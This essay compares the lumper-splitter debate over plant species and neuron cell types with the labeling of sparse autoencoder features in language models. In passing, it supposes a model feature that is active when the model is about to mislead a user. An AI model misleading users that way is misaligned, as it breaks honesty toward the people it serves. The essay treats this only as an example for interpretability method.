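# Lumping and splitting in the classification of neurons, and what it suggests for labeling features in artificial networks

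## What is being grouped: neurons, species and network features

Given the same collection of things, a lumper prefers a few broad groups and a splitter prefers many narrow ones. The terms come from nineteenth-century natural history, where botanists disagreed about how many species of plant they were looking at, and scholars have since applied them to languages, diseases, periods of history and brain cells. The disagreement raises the question of whether a grouping reflects structure in the world or exists only because someone sorted finely enough to produce it. Groupings that reflect such structure, which philosophers call natural categories or natural kinds, support predictions beyond the properties that people used to form them.

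Neuroscientists face this question when they divide neurons into cell types, which are groups of cells treated as one kind because they share properties that other cells lack. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks, have faced a version of it. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break a network's internal activity into thousands or millions of components, called features, and give some of them names such as "deception" or "fear". Changing the SAE's settings changes the list of features. Neuroscientists have argued about the question for longer and with more evidence than interpretability researchers have, and botanists have argued about it for longer than either.

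### Lumpers and splitters

The Oxford English Dictionary credited the terms "lumper" and "splitter" to Charles Darwin, based on one sentence in his letter to J. D. Hooker of 1 August 1857: "It is good to have hair-splitters & lumpers." Darwin was counting how many species in large and small genera had named varieties, and he wanted Hooker, a botanist at Kew, to suggest catalogs of regional plants that marked these varieties. The remark seems to be about sampling. Darwin's tally would depend on who had compiled each catalog, so it helped to have compilers of both kinds.

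The terms "lumping" and "splitting" predate Darwin's use of them. *Whence Lumpers and Splitters?* (2014), by Glenn Branch of the National Center for Science Education, gives the earliest uses he found. "Lumper" appears in a paper that the botanist Charles Babington read in 1840, and "hair-splitting" is paired with "lumping" in an 1845 article by the naturalist Edward Newman, who hoped that both were on their way out. A century later, the paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson still used the pair in his classification of mammals. He reported critics' complaints that splitters put two animals in different genera if they can tell them apart and in different species if they cannot, and that lumpers call a carnivore a cat unless it is a dog or a bear.

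Watson's letter to Darwin of 13 August 1855 documents the size of the disagreement better than Darwin's does. Hewett Cottrell Watson, a botanist who mapped where British plants grow, took Hooker as the typical lumper and the Frenchman Alexis Jordan as the typical splitter. He estimated that Hooker would reduce the vascular plants (ferns, conifers and flowering plants) to 60,000 species or perhaps far fewer, while Jordan would raise them to 300,000. His list of hard cases included the bramble, which Linnaeus had described as a single species. Some later botanists split it into 50 to 100 species, and others into about half a dozen.

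Watson also saw that part of the quarrel was about rank. He wrote that one could never equate a species of Hooker's with a species of Jordan's, but that one might come close by equating it with a *genus* of Jordan's, the next level up. Two botanists may therefore recognize much the same groups and still report very different numbers of species, because they use "species" for different levels of the same hierarchy.

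In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin used disagreements over species counts as evidence that species begin as varieties. He reported that, for the same set of British genera, Babington listed 251 species and George Bentham 112, a difference of 139 "doubtful forms". He also recalled comparing birds from the Galápagos islands and being struck by how "vague and arbitrary" the line between species and varieties was. If species begin as varieties, many forms should be partway between the two, and competent naturalists should disagree about how to classify them. Disputes over counts can therefore come from real gradation in the things counted as well as from carelessness in counting.

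Whether a classifier lumps or splits can also depend on how much material they have seen. Hooker wrote to Darwin on 15 January 1858 that Bentham, after studying every British species in specimens from all parts of the world, had turned out "as great a lumper as I am! and worse." Bentham's wider sample filled in the gaps between forms. In the brain, however, larger samples of cells have mostly increased the number of proposed types.

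Botanists' naming habits also mattered, and could leave the most variable plants with the fewest named varieties. Watson explained to Darwin in a letter of 23 February 1858 that botanists name a species' varieties if there are only one or two and they are easy to describe, but pass over them as too numerous to record if there are a great many. In his manual, Babington called the common knotgrass "extremely variable" but named only one variety, which he included because botanists on the Continent had ranked it as a species.

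### How a cell taxonomy is made

A little over a century ago, Santiago Ramón y Cajal sorted neurons by shape, because stained tissue showed him little else. Most large taxonomies now start from gene activity. Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same genes but uses only some of them, and an active gene produces RNA. The set of RNA molecules in a cell, its transcriptome, therefore shows which genes are active and how strongly.

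A common way to read transcriptomes one cell at a time is to break tissue into loose cells and run them through a device that encloses each cell in a droplet with a tiny bead. The bead carries short stretches of DNA that act as a barcode. The cell bursts, its RNA sticks to the bead, and enzymes copy the RNA into DNA that includes the barcode. Laboratories can then sequence material from thousands of cells in one batch and still trace each molecule to the cell it came from.

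This yields a table with a row for every cell, a column for every gene and a count in each box. The table is very wide, and it is noisy because sequencing catches only part of a cell's RNA and many boxes hold a zero. Analysts usually keep only the genes that vary most from cell to cell and compress those into a much smaller number of combined dimensions. An algorithm then groups cells that lie close together into clusters. A cluster is any group the algorithm returns, and researchers must still decide whether it is a cell type.

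Many analysts run the algorithm again inside each cluster and keep dividing until no further split passes some threshold, such as a minimum number of genes whose activity differs between the two sides. Requiring ten such genes produces fewer clusters than requiring three. The analyst then measures how similar the final clusters are and joins the closest into larger groups, and those into still larger ones, which gives a tree.

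*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023), from a research consortium called the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network, presents one such tree for the whole adult mouse brain. The team sequenced about 7 million cells, roughly 5% of the cells in a mouse brain, and kept some 4.3 million that passed quality checks. Repeated clustering gave a first draft of 5,283 clusters. The team then compared every pair of clusters and found 8,460 genes whose activity told clusters apart.

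To build the tree, the team had to decide which of those genes to use in measuring similarity. It tried several sets and chose the genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off. The clusters correlated least with one another on these genes, which made the broad relations among them clearest. That was a good reason for the choice, but a different set of genes would have given a somewhat different tree.

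The team made further judgment calls at the end. It removed "noise" clusters that the first checks had missed, many of them pairs of cells that had stuck together and been counted as one, which left about 4 million cells. It added 1,687 cell nuclei, in 33 clusters, to cover midbrain and hindbrain types largely missing from the main sample. It also moved a small fraction of the clusters within the tree. Separately, the team imaged RNA in thin slices of intact brain, which showed where each cluster's cells lie.

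The finished atlas has four nested levels: 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. A class is a broad group, such as the dopamine-producing neurons of the midbrain. On average, a class contains about ten subclasses, and a supertype contains four or five clusters. Neurons make up 29 of the 34 classes and 98% of the clusters. The rest cover supporting cells, blood vessels and immune cells.

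The atlas does not settle how many types of cell a mouse brain has. It describes its finest level as "clusters or types", which suggests 5,322, but its tree has four levels and does not specify which of them should be called types. In a 2022 review of the field, Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute for Brain Science called it an open question how far such clusters represent true cell types and which level of granularity is right. Hooker and Jordan similarly left open which level should be called "species".

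### How a network feature is made

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers, h, called its activations. Engineers often call the positions in this list neurons, though "unit" avoids confusion with brain cells.

Single units are poor candidates for names. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has units by giving each thing its own combination of units, which amounts to its own direction in the space of possible activations. If that is right, researchers should look for these directions, and an SAE is one way to do so.

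An SAE is itself a small neural network, and it has two parts. The encoder turns h into a longer list z, the sparse code:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

W is a table of weights and b a list of offsets, and training sets both. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The length of z, written m below, is the dictionary size, the number of features the SAE is allowed to learn. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from z:

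ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Each d is a direction, c is a constant offset, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. If only features 7 and 212 are active on some token, at strengths 3 and 1, the reconstruction is 3d₇ + d₂₁₂ + c. A feature is one of these directions together with its activation pattern, meaning the tokens on which its entry in z is above zero and by how much.

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large sample of activations. In the standard version the loss is

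‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The researcher sets the penalty's weight, λ. With a high λ, the SAE uses few features for each token and its reconstruction error is larger.

Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct than penalizing their total strength. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that number almost never changes when the weights move slightly, so the training procedure can't use it to determine how to adjust them. Researchers also usually fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking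 all the numbers in z and lengthening the directions to match.

The penalty also reduces the activation of features that should be strongly active. A popular alternative, the "top-k" SAE, drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of z for each token and sets the others to zero, so the researcher fixes the number of active features directly. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for k.

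Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of activity from a model layer with 512 units. Their dictionary sizes ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they did most of their detailed analysis on a single run with 4,096. An SAE's designer chooses the dictionary size before training, whereas a biologist who clusters cells influences the number of clusters through thresholds and learns the number afterward. The dictionary size is only an upper limit on the number of features the SAE uses, since some never activate. Barez and colleagues put these "dead" features at 10 to 50% of the dictionary in a badly tuned SAE.

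Cell types and SAE features also group things differently. Each cell belongs to exactly one cluster, supertype, subclass and class, whereas an SAE describes each token by a combination of features. A token can activate dozens of them at once, each accounting for part of its activations. The standard SAE returns these features as a list with no hierarchy. A cell also exists in the tissue before anyone clusters it, while nobody knows in advance whether a given direction in an SAE's dictionary corresponds to something the network uses.

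Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, so researchers name the features after training. A researcher runs a large body of text through the network, collects the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. If the top passages all concern the sides of rivers, the label might be "river bank". Because there are many thousands of features, researchers often have another language model write the labels from the same kind of evidence. In either case, the label is a guess about what the feature represents.

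The feature being labeled can change in three ways. In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger SAE replace one broad feature in a smaller SAE. For example, separate features for investment banks and river banks might replace a single feature for "bank". In feature absorption, a broad feature fails to fire on cases where a narrower feature fires instead. A feature for words beginning with S may not fire on "short" because a feature for that word is active. Features also depend on the seed, the number that sets an SAE's random starting point, so two seeds can produce different sets of features from the same data.

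### Borrowing from systematics

Interpretability researchers might look for guidance in an older science of classification, as neuroscientists already have. In 2017 Zeng and Joshua Sanes, a neurobiologist at Harvard, proposed principles for sorting neurons that they took from systematics, the branch of biology that classifies organisms. Many biologists define a species by reproductive isolation, counting two populations as separate species if they do not interbreed. Zeng and Sanes set that definition aside because neurons do not breed.

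Other biologists define species by descent. The nearest equivalent for neurons within one animal would be lineage, the sequence of cell divisions that produced each cell, but lineage is a poor way to sort them. In the spinal cord, the sister cell of a motor neuron can be an astrocyte, which is not a neuron, and in the retina a single parent cell can produce every major class of neuron.

Zeng and Sanes kept the school of systematics that groups organisms by their overall similarity across many measured properties. They drew working rules from it. Classifiers should use several criteria, state them as explicit, quantitative rules, and arrange groups in a hierarchy so that coarse and fine divisions can both stand. They should draw boundaries where the variation has gaps, ignore variation that runs smoothly from one cell to the next, and treat the resulting groups as hypotheses that later evidence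 may overturn. Zeng's 2022 review again gave descent a larger role, in the form of evolution over many generations of animals. It treats cell types as products of evolution and holds that the genome encodes their identities. SAE features neither interbreed nor inherit a genome, so of the approaches that Zeng and Sanes considered, similarity applies to them most directly.

Interpretability researchers have worried from early on about whether features are real. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They did not take a side, but they thought the recurrence of similar features in different models suggested that features exist in some sense beyond any single model. Watson had warned Darwin of much the same problem in 1858. He wrote that patiently counting named varieties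 would establish what botanists had done, but not whether they had "followed external nature, or acted on an internal bias". If the number of groups depends on the method, what would show that a given group is real?

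## Whether similarity alone can define a natural category

On one view, a group is real when its members closely resemble one another across many properties. Zeng and Sanes based their rules for sorting neurons on this idea, and most clustering of cells depends on it. Biologists had already tried using it to classify whole organisms, and the objections they met also apply to neurons and, with some changes, to features in artificial networks.

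### Overall similarity

Phenetics, also called numerical taxonomy, tried to classify organisms by similarity alone. Pheneticists recorded as many properties of each organism as they could, computed a distance between every pair of organisms, and grouped those that were close together. They deliberately left out ancestry because most of the evolutionary past can't be observed, and a classification that depends on guesses about it may have to change with every new guess. The method needed computers, and Frozen Evolution, a website on evolutionary biology, dates the first serious attempts to a 1957 paper by Charles Michener and Robert Sokal. Sokal and Peter Sneath later wrote a textbook on the method, *Numerical Taxonomy* (1973). Pheneticists expected that a program given enough traits would produce an objective hierarchy.

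Grouping cells by similarity requires choosing how much each gene counts. Suppose that two genes have activity levels of 2 and 10 in cell A, 3 and 4 in cell B, and 8 and 9 in cell C. Adding up the differences puts A at a distance of 7 from both B (1 + 6) and C (6 + 1). Counting the first gene double groups A with B, at a distance of 8 rather than 13, while counting the second gene double groups A with C, by the same distances. Equal weights are also a choice, and here they don't settle which cell A belongs with. Someone must also decide how far apart two groups can be before the program stops joining them. With the first gene doubled, a limit of 5 leaves three groups, a limit of 10 leaves two, and a limit of 20 leaves one.

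Any two things have countless properties in common, so how similar they are depends on which properties a classifier picks and how much weight each one gets. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this argument in 1972, and Gross (2023) applies it to cells in *Do Single-cell Experiments Challenge the Concept of Cell Type?* Pheneticists hoped to avoid the problem by measuring more properties. Their "asymptote hypothesis" held that as properties are added, the similarity between two organisms settles at a fixed value, so the choice of properties stops mattering. Gross doubts this, because items in data with very many dimensions tend to be about equally far from one another. Adding thousands of genes can therefore make groups harder to distinguish, although it can also make them clearer.

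Similarity can also produce the wrong groups. A caterpillar looks much more like other caterpillars than like the butterfly it turns into, and in many species males and females differ sharply. The philosopher Marc Ereshefsky objected that a pheneticist would have to separate the caterpillar from the butterfly and the males from the females. Gross sees the same difficulty with cells. A difference in a few genes could change what a cell does, while two closely related cells may differ in many genes only because they are at different stages of dividing.

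The philosopher Tim Lewens has defended a more modest phenetics, which compares organisms only on "natural" properties. Biologists can use the resulting general-purpose classification as a starting point and refine it when it conflicts with other evidence. Gross grants that this may be respectable, but it gives up the original promise of phenetics, since someone has to know some biology to say which properties are natural.

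A sparse autoencoder's loss determines which differences it captures. Squared error measures a discrepancy by its size in the activations, whether or not later layers respond to it. The autoencoder may therefore use many features to represent large variation that doesn't affect the output and miss a small component that does, much as a clustering program may separate cells by whether they are about to divide rather than by type.

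### Clustering without theory

Many biologists have presented single-cell clustering as a way to avoid such choices. Gross quotes several, including Zeng, who call the measurements "unbiased" and want a "data-driven" classification. He argues that they have revived phenetics and the hope of classifying without theory, by which he means without any prior assumption about the underlying biology.

Much of Gross's evidence comes from the choices analysts make. They typically measure RNA and leave out proteins and other molecules, which assumes that RNA is enough. The number of combined dimensions they keep affects which clusters appear. In a comparison of methods that Gross reproduces, one method cleanly separates groups of cells that run together under another. t-SNE, a popular method for laying cells out on a map, has a random element and gives a different map on each run, as an SAE gives different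 features with a new seed. An analyst could automate these choices, but would then have to choose what the automation should optimize.

Clustering algorithms also rely on assumptions about what a type looks like. The widely used k-means algorithm requires the number of clusters in advance, returns that many whether or not the cells form discrete groups, and tends to find round clusters. It may therefore miss a rare type or report a group that does not exist. An SAE's designer similarly assumes that activations are sums of fixed directions and that only a few directions matter for any one token. If the network represents something in another way, the SAE will still return directions.

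Clusters computed from gene activity alone often match types that anatomists and physiologists had named long before, which suggests that the clusters reflect more than the analysts' choices. How strong this evidence is depends on how the analysts chose their settings. Gross points out that they judge clustering methods by running them on cells whose types they already know, and prefer the methods that recover those types. A match with those same types then shows very little. If analysts tune a method on blood cells and it then recovers known types in the retina, the match is better evidence because the method wasn't tuned to produce it.

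Even then, a match with known cell types supports the classification only at the level of those types. A method that separates rods from cones may still divide a continuous range of cells arbitrarily further down the tree. Lumpers and splitters disagree mainly about these finer divisions, where there are often no previously named types to recover. Similarly, a feature for Korean text is unsurprising in a model that processes Korean, and finding one is weak support for a feature labeled "deception" in the same dictionary.

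Gross also observes that biologists usually do not accept a new type on the basis of transcriptomes alone. They also want evidence that its cells do something different. He suggests that biologists could use clustering and older knowledge to correct each other until they reach a "reflective equilibrium", the best compromise between the data and what they had reason to think beforehand. If so, freedom from theory was the wrong goal, because a choice of properties does little harm as long as later evidence can show that it was a bad one.

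### What a species is and how to detect one

Systematists made progress on their own dispute by separating two questions they had long treated as one. By 2005 they had at least 24 named species concepts. Some required that two species be unable to interbreed, others that they occupy different ecological niches, and others that they be distinguishable by some fixed difference. These definitions often gave different numbers of species for the same organisms.

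The zoologist Kevin de Queiroz argued in *Different species problems and their resolution* (2005) that the rival definitions of species share one idea. All modern definitions equate a species with a separately evolving lineage, meaning a set of connected populations that continues through time and evolves apart from others. They conflict because each adds a further condition that a lineage must meet to count as a species. De Queiroz proposed removing these conditions from the definition and using them as evidence of separation. If two populations do not interbreed, or look different, they have probably separated, and that separation makes them two species.

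The conditions conflict because diverging populations meet them at different times. *Cell types as species* (Doyle, 2022) illustrates this with one species that splits in two and acquires seven differences as it does. Everyone counts one species at the start and two at the end. During the "gray zone" in between, a systematist who goes by appearance may already count two species while one who requires reproductive isolation still counts one. The differences arise in another order in other organisms, so no criterion is always met first.

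Under de Queiroz's proposal, these two systematists now agree on what a species is. They have different evidence about whether lineages have separated, and they can combine it. The biologist Massimo Pigliucci objected that the definition was too broad because it did not distinguish species from lineages that had not yet diverged enough. De Queiroz replied that such lineages are already species, however alike they look.

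The proposal eased the dispute but did not end it. Doyle reports that systematists had a little over 20 species concepts by the end of the 1990s and, by one count, 34 two decades later. They still have to judge when two populations are evolving separately, which is a matter of degree, and they now often use genetic models to do so. *Advances in biodiversity*, a paper on the DNA of microbes, points out that the definition assumes organisms get their genes from their parents. Bacteria also pick up genes from unrelated neighbors, which makes their lineages harder to define.

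Neuroscientists could make the same move if they had a concept underlying their criteria. Doyle suggests redrawing the gray zone for cells, using shape, physiology, location and transcriptome as the criteria that may disagree. The literal counterpart of a lineage is the sequence of cell divisions, which Zeng and Sanes had good reason to reject. Gene-regulatory identity is a better candidate. The cells of an animal share one network of genes that switch each other on and off, and some biologists, following Stuart Kauffman, think of a cell type as a stable state of that network, to which a cell tends to return after a small disturbance. Bo Xia and Itai Yanai's proposed "periodic table" of cell types also relies on regulation, comparing cells only by the genes in what they call core regulatory complexes.

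If a cell type is a regulatory state, then a neuron's shape and electrical behavior are evidence of that state, and two clusters that differ only because some of the cells were recently active would be one type. Biologists have not agreed on this definition, but it would at least specify what their criteria are meant to detect.

For features, the best candidate for a natural category is a variable that earlier layers compute and later layers use. An SAE's direction would then be one piece of evidence for such a variable, and the effect of changing the activations along that direction would be another. This would help with some disagreements between SAEs. If one SAE has a single feature for "bank" and another has two, researchers can test whether later layers use the distinction without first deciding which SAE is right.

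The parallel is imperfect because several lists of variables may fit a network's computation equally well. Whether two populations have split into separate lineages is a fact about their past, even if it was unclear for a time. But if a network's later layers use both the distinction between animals and plants and the one between cats and dogs, a list with one variable for "animal" and a list with separate variables for "cat" and "dog" can each describe part of what the network does.

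Features also raise the question of what they represent. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, the thing it stands for. Researchers might establish that a network uses a certain direction and still not know whether it stands for cats or for anything shaped like a cat. Systematics does not help with this part of labeling, because species do not stand for anything.

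### What makes a category natural

The most widely accepted condition for a natural kind, according to Khalidi (2023) in *Natural Kinds*, is that the category be projectible, meaning that knowing something belongs to it justifies predictions about the thing's other properties. If a sample is beryllium, we can predict that it will melt at 1560 K. Knowing that it weighs a kilogram, or that it is an element whose name begins with "b", doesn't support comparable predictions. Chakravartty points out in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism* that people who think kinds exist independently of us and people who think we make them up both accept successful prediction as the mark of a kind, but disagree about how to explain that success.

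The similarity used to form a group is not enough to meet this condition, because the members must also be alike in ways that the algorithm did not use to group them. If a labeler named a feature "deception" after reading its top passages, the fact that those passages are all about lying would not be enough.

The main accounts of natural kinds differ in what they require beyond successful prediction. Richard Boyd's account, which many philosophers of biology favor, defines a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, along with the mechanisms that cause them to do so. Members need not have every property in the cluster, which suits biology, where exceptions are common. Boyd thought the mechanisms in a species include interbreeding, shared pressures of natural selection and limits on how the organisms can develop.

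Suppose a feature is active on stories about liars and also when the model is about to mislead a user, and that suppressing it makes the model's answers more honest. On Boyd's account, a researcher who labels this feature "deception" makes the strong claim that some mechanism in the network causes these properties to occur together. To support that claim, the researcher would have to find the mechanism, and a list of passages that activate the feature is far from enough.

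Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that Boyd is wrong to require a mechanism that holds a kind's properties together. No mechanism keeps an electron's mass and charge together, as far as anyone knows, yet electrons are among the clearest examples of a kind. Mechanisms can also split a kind. Natural selection that favors large and small beaks over medium ones may eventually divide a bird species, but until then an ecologist can still predict a great deal about its members. Khalidi adds that different mechanisms can produce the same kind. Chromosomes determine sex in humans, and temperature often does in reptiles, yet biologists use "male" and "female" for both. He keeps Boyd's emphasis on causes but doesn't require a mechanism. Instead, he identifies kinds with properties, or sets of properties, that typically cause many others. A "deception" feature would meet that standard if it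 had a range of effects on the model's behavior.

Slater proposes that the properties need only be stably clustered. He compares them to five friends who go everywhere together, so that if you see three at the mall, the other two are probably there. Likewise, finding some of a kind's properties in a thing must make it probable that the thing has the rest, and this must remain true across the changes in circumstances that matter for the inquiry. A doctor needs to know whether a heart attack would have been less serious if treatment had come sooner, but not whether it would have been less serious if humans had evolved differently. A category can therefore be a natural kind in one science or setting but not in another. Slater gives the example of cell types whose properties may cluster stably in the body but not in a dish.

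By Slater's standard, someone who labels a feature "deception" claims that a few signs of deception are good grounds for expecting the others, within a stated range. That range might be limited to one layer of one model in ordinary conversation, and the claim could fail when the model writes code or works as an agent. Of the accounts considered here, Slater's seems the most useful to interpretability researchers, because they can test such a claim before they understand the mechanism and must say where it is supposed to hold.

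Pluralists think several classifications of the same things can be correct at once. John Dupré, who calls his version "promiscuous realism", used the example of garlic and onions. Botanists placed them in the lily family, but cooks have good reason to keep them apart from lilies. Both groupings reflect real similarities, and neither is the only correct one. Khalidi, himself a realist, agrees that people can have an interest in a classification without having invented what it describes.

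Williams and colleagues apply this view to neural networks. They criticize the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, and argue that feature splitting looks like a defect only under that assumption. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and would expect the best one to vary with the purpose. A pluralist could therefore keep the label "deception" for a feature in a small SAE and "fraud" and "white lies" for features in a larger one.

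This is a good defense of feature splitting, but not of feature absorption. Suppose a "deception" feature doesn't fire on perjury because a perjury feature fires instead. Anyone who relies on the "deception" label to find deception will miss perjury. Even if there are several good ways to classify a network's activity, a given SAE's output may not be one of them.

Conventionalists hold that kinds depend on our thinking of them as kinds. Khalidi illustrates this with butchers, who cut up the same cow differently in Britain and the United States. If features are like cuts of beef, "deception" is only a convenient name for a pattern of activation. A researcher who uses the name can still be wrong about when the feature will fire, but does not claim that the network separates deception from other things. Realists answer that it would be a fluke for a category to keep yielding new and accurate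 predictions if it matched nothing in the world. The strength of that argument depends on the category's record of predictions, and a new label does not yet have such a record.

### How far cells and features are alike

Cells exist before anyone clusters them, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces the features. This weakens neuron classification as a precedent for labeling features, but less than it first seems. The network's activations also exist beforehand, and a feature corresponds to a cluster, which is also the output of a method. Still, a biologist who doubts a cluster can go back to its cells, stain them or record from similar ones, and find out what they have in common besides their place in the cluster. A researcher who doubts a feature can go back to the tokens that activate it, but each token also activates other features, and the SAE in doubt determines how the token's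 activations are divided among them.

Features can overlap on a single token, which weakens the precedent further, especially where biologists argue about boundaries and counts. Zeng and Sanes's rule of drawing boundaries at gaps in the variation assumes that each cell falls on one side or the other. When a program splits a cluster of cells, every cell goes into exactly one of the parts, but the features that replace a broad feature in a larger SAE can overlap and can miss some of the cases it covered. Doyle mentions a proposal to give each cell a probability of belonging to several types, but this doesn't quite describe overlapping features either, because a token in a story about a dishonest banker involves both dishonesty and banking rather than falling partway between them.

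In this respect, a feature is more like one of the combined dimensions that analysts compute before clustering cells than like a cell type, since every cell has some amount of each dimension. Biologists' arguments about whether such a dimension reflects a set of genes that work together may be a closer precedent for labeling features than their arguments about cell types. The accounts of natural kinds carry over more easily because they allow one thing to belong to several kinds, as a sample of beryllium is also a sample of metal.

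Biologists can explain why similar neurons appear in every mouse, because development produces each neuron and evolution shaped the genome that guides development. A feature has two histories. The network's training produced whatever variables the network uses, and the SAE's training produced the directions that researchers examine. Only the network's training is comparable to development. Training the SAE is more like adjusting a microscope, so watching a feature form during that process doesn't show how the network came to use a variable.

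Most systematists would not count an animal on another planet as a tiger, however exact the resemblance, because it would not share the tiger's ancestry. Two language models that different companies trained from scratch also have no common ancestor, although they may have learned from much of the same text. If belonging to a kind required shared ancestry, the models' "deception" features could not belong to one kind. On Slater's account they could, provided that the same properties cluster in both models.

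A network's training is easier to observe than evolution or development. Gross notes that leaving history out of a classification made more sense for species, whose past biologists have to infer, than for cells, whose development they can often watch. It makes even less sense for a network if researchers can use copies saved during training to look for when a variable appeared.

Researchers can also rerun a network on exactly the same input, or change one part of its activity without changing the rest. This strengthens the case for borrowing biologists' standards, because tests that are slow or impossible in an animal are often easy in a network. Gross considers the objection that his complaints apply only to today's noisy and incomplete measurements, and that a perfect single-cell experiment would settle how to classify cells. A neural network comes close to that perfect case, since researchers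 can record every activation without error. They still have to choose a layer, a dictionary size and a penalty, so Gross seems right that better data would not remove the need to choose.

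## Evidence from changing the resolution on the same data

A researcher can test how much a classification depends on the analyst's settings by sorting more finely and checking whether the groups persist. A group with real gaps around it should survive, though it may split into subgroups, while a group whose edges fall within smooth variation should break up differently at each setting. Neuroscientists have run a rough version of this experiment for a decade, because each new brain survey sequenced more cells than the one before.

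### From three somatostatin types to 73

Somatostatin interneurons are inhibitory cells of the cortex that contain the signaling molecule somatostatin. In *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy*, Agmon and Barth (2024) trace how many types of these cells successive sequencing studies proposed. One of the first large studies proposed three, later ones proposed six, then about 20, then 45, and the atlas of the whole mouse brain has 73 clusters. Agmon and Barth, who work with these cells in the laboratory, call their history "unabashedly biased". They object that dividing an experiment's neurons into 73 types defeats the purpose of classifying them, which is to simplify the data.

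The totals overstate how much finer the sorting became, because the later studies also covered more of the brain. The six types came from visual cortex alone. The 45 came from the hippocampus and the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain, and 14 of them occurred only in the hippocampus. The neocortex therefore had 31 types, compared with 38 of the 73 clusters in the whole-brain atlas. About three-quarters of the increase from 45 to 73 came from tissue outside the neocortex.

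More cells, deeper sequencing and different software also raise the number of clusters. Harris, Hochgerner and colleagues (2018), in *Classes and continua of hippocampal CA1 inhibitory neurons revealed by single-cell transcriptomics*, measured these effects one at a time. They sequenced 3,663 inhibitory cells from CA1, a part of the mouse hippocampus with a fairly simple structure, and found 10 major groups and 49 clusters. Harris and colleagues wanted to know whether CA1 was really more diverse than visual cortex, because an earlier study had found only 23 clusters among 761 inhibitory cells there.

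Harris and colleagues ran their own algorithm on the visual cortex data and got 30 clusters, seven more than the original analysts had found in the same cells. When they reran the analysis on random subsets of their CA1 cells, the number of clusters rose roughly linearly with the number of cells. It also rose roughly linearly with the number of RNA molecules counted per cell, which they lowered to simulate shallower sequencing. The visual cortex data behaved in much the same way. The team concluded that sample size and software explained the difference in cluster counts between the two datasets better than biology did, and they expected a larger sample to yield still more clusters. A looser rule for merging clusters also increases their number.

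Some of the extra clusters were probably real. One of the seven in visual cortex held cells that the original analysis had placed among the neurogliaform cells, a common inhibitory type. These cells did not express the usual neurogliaform genes, and the genes they did express matched those of the single-bouquet cell, a type already known to anatomists. Finer sorting also led to some lumping. Three kinds of CA1 cell that earlier papers had described separately matched a single, very distinct cluster. The team then stained brain tissue for the cluster's marker molecules, and the results were consistent with one type.

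### A continuum cut into clusters

The 10 major groups in CA1 were clearly separate, but many of the clusters within them seemed to blend into one another. To check, Harris and colleagues took pairs of clusters and scored each cell by how much better its gene activity fitted one cluster than the other. The scores form two humps with little between them if there is a gap between the clusters, and a single hump if the variation is continuous. The team summarized the result as d′, which grows with the distance between the two clusters' scores relative to their spread.

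For basket cells and axo-axonic cells, two types that anatomists have long distinguished, d′ was 7.2. For ivy cells and one kind of neurogliaform cell, it was 1.5, and the scores formed a single hump. For a third pair, it was 3.1, and the scores were mostly continuous, with a slight sign of two humps. Harris and colleagues remarked that whether two clusters are discrete is a matter of degree, much as Darwin had found with species and varieties.

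A continuum has no correct number of clusters. For example, suppose a gene's activity varies evenly from 0 to 60 across some cells. An analyst divides this range into as many equal clusters as possible, with the averages of neighboring clusters differing by at least some minimum. A minimum of 20 gives 3 clusters, a minimum of 10 gives 6, and a minimum of 3 gives 20. If each cluster must instead contain at least 50 cells, 300 cells allow 6 clusters and 1,000 cells allow 20.

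Now suppose the cells lie in two clumps, one between 8 and 12 and the other between 48 and 52. Cutting either clump in half would give averages only 2 apart, which is below all three minimums, so both clumps stay whole at every setting. A count that stays the same over a wide range of settings is evidence of a gap. If the count instead rises steadily with finer settings or a larger sample, as it did in CA1, that suggests at least some of the boundaries cut through a continuum, although rare types that appear only in a large sample would also raise the count.

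Harris and colleagues added a second description alongside the clusters, a single continuous variable that predicted the activity of many genes. The variable was high in cells that connect to their targets near the cell body, and genes for fast firing were also more active in these cells. It was low in cells that connect to distant branches or to other inhibitory cells. Many of the same genes changed with it in the same direction across very different types, and a cell's cluster was not enough to predict the variable's value. An analyst who kept splitting would have divided this trend separately within each group and might never have noticed that the groups shared it.

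Agmon and Barth would stop splitting at the supertype, the level above the cluster. The study with 45 types grouped them into 12 supertypes, ten of which occur in the neocortex. In their best matching of the two taxonomies, nine of these ten each correspond to a single supertype in the whole-brain atlas, and the tenth corresponds to three. This is good stability, although across only one change of taxonomy. The supertypes also agree reasonably well with types that other researchers defined partly by shape and electrical behavior.

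Below that level, Agmon and Barth suspect that many differences come from a cell's depth in the cortex or its recent activity. Harris and colleagues had found modest support for the role of activity. In somatostatin cells, the genes that followed the team's continuous variable tended to be those that respond when a mouse kept in the dark sees light, with a correlation of 0.26. Agmon and Barth compare such differences to those among a plant's leaves, which may be smaller in the sun and larger in the shade while its flowers keep the same structure. They think recent taxonomies have paid too much attention to differences of this kind.

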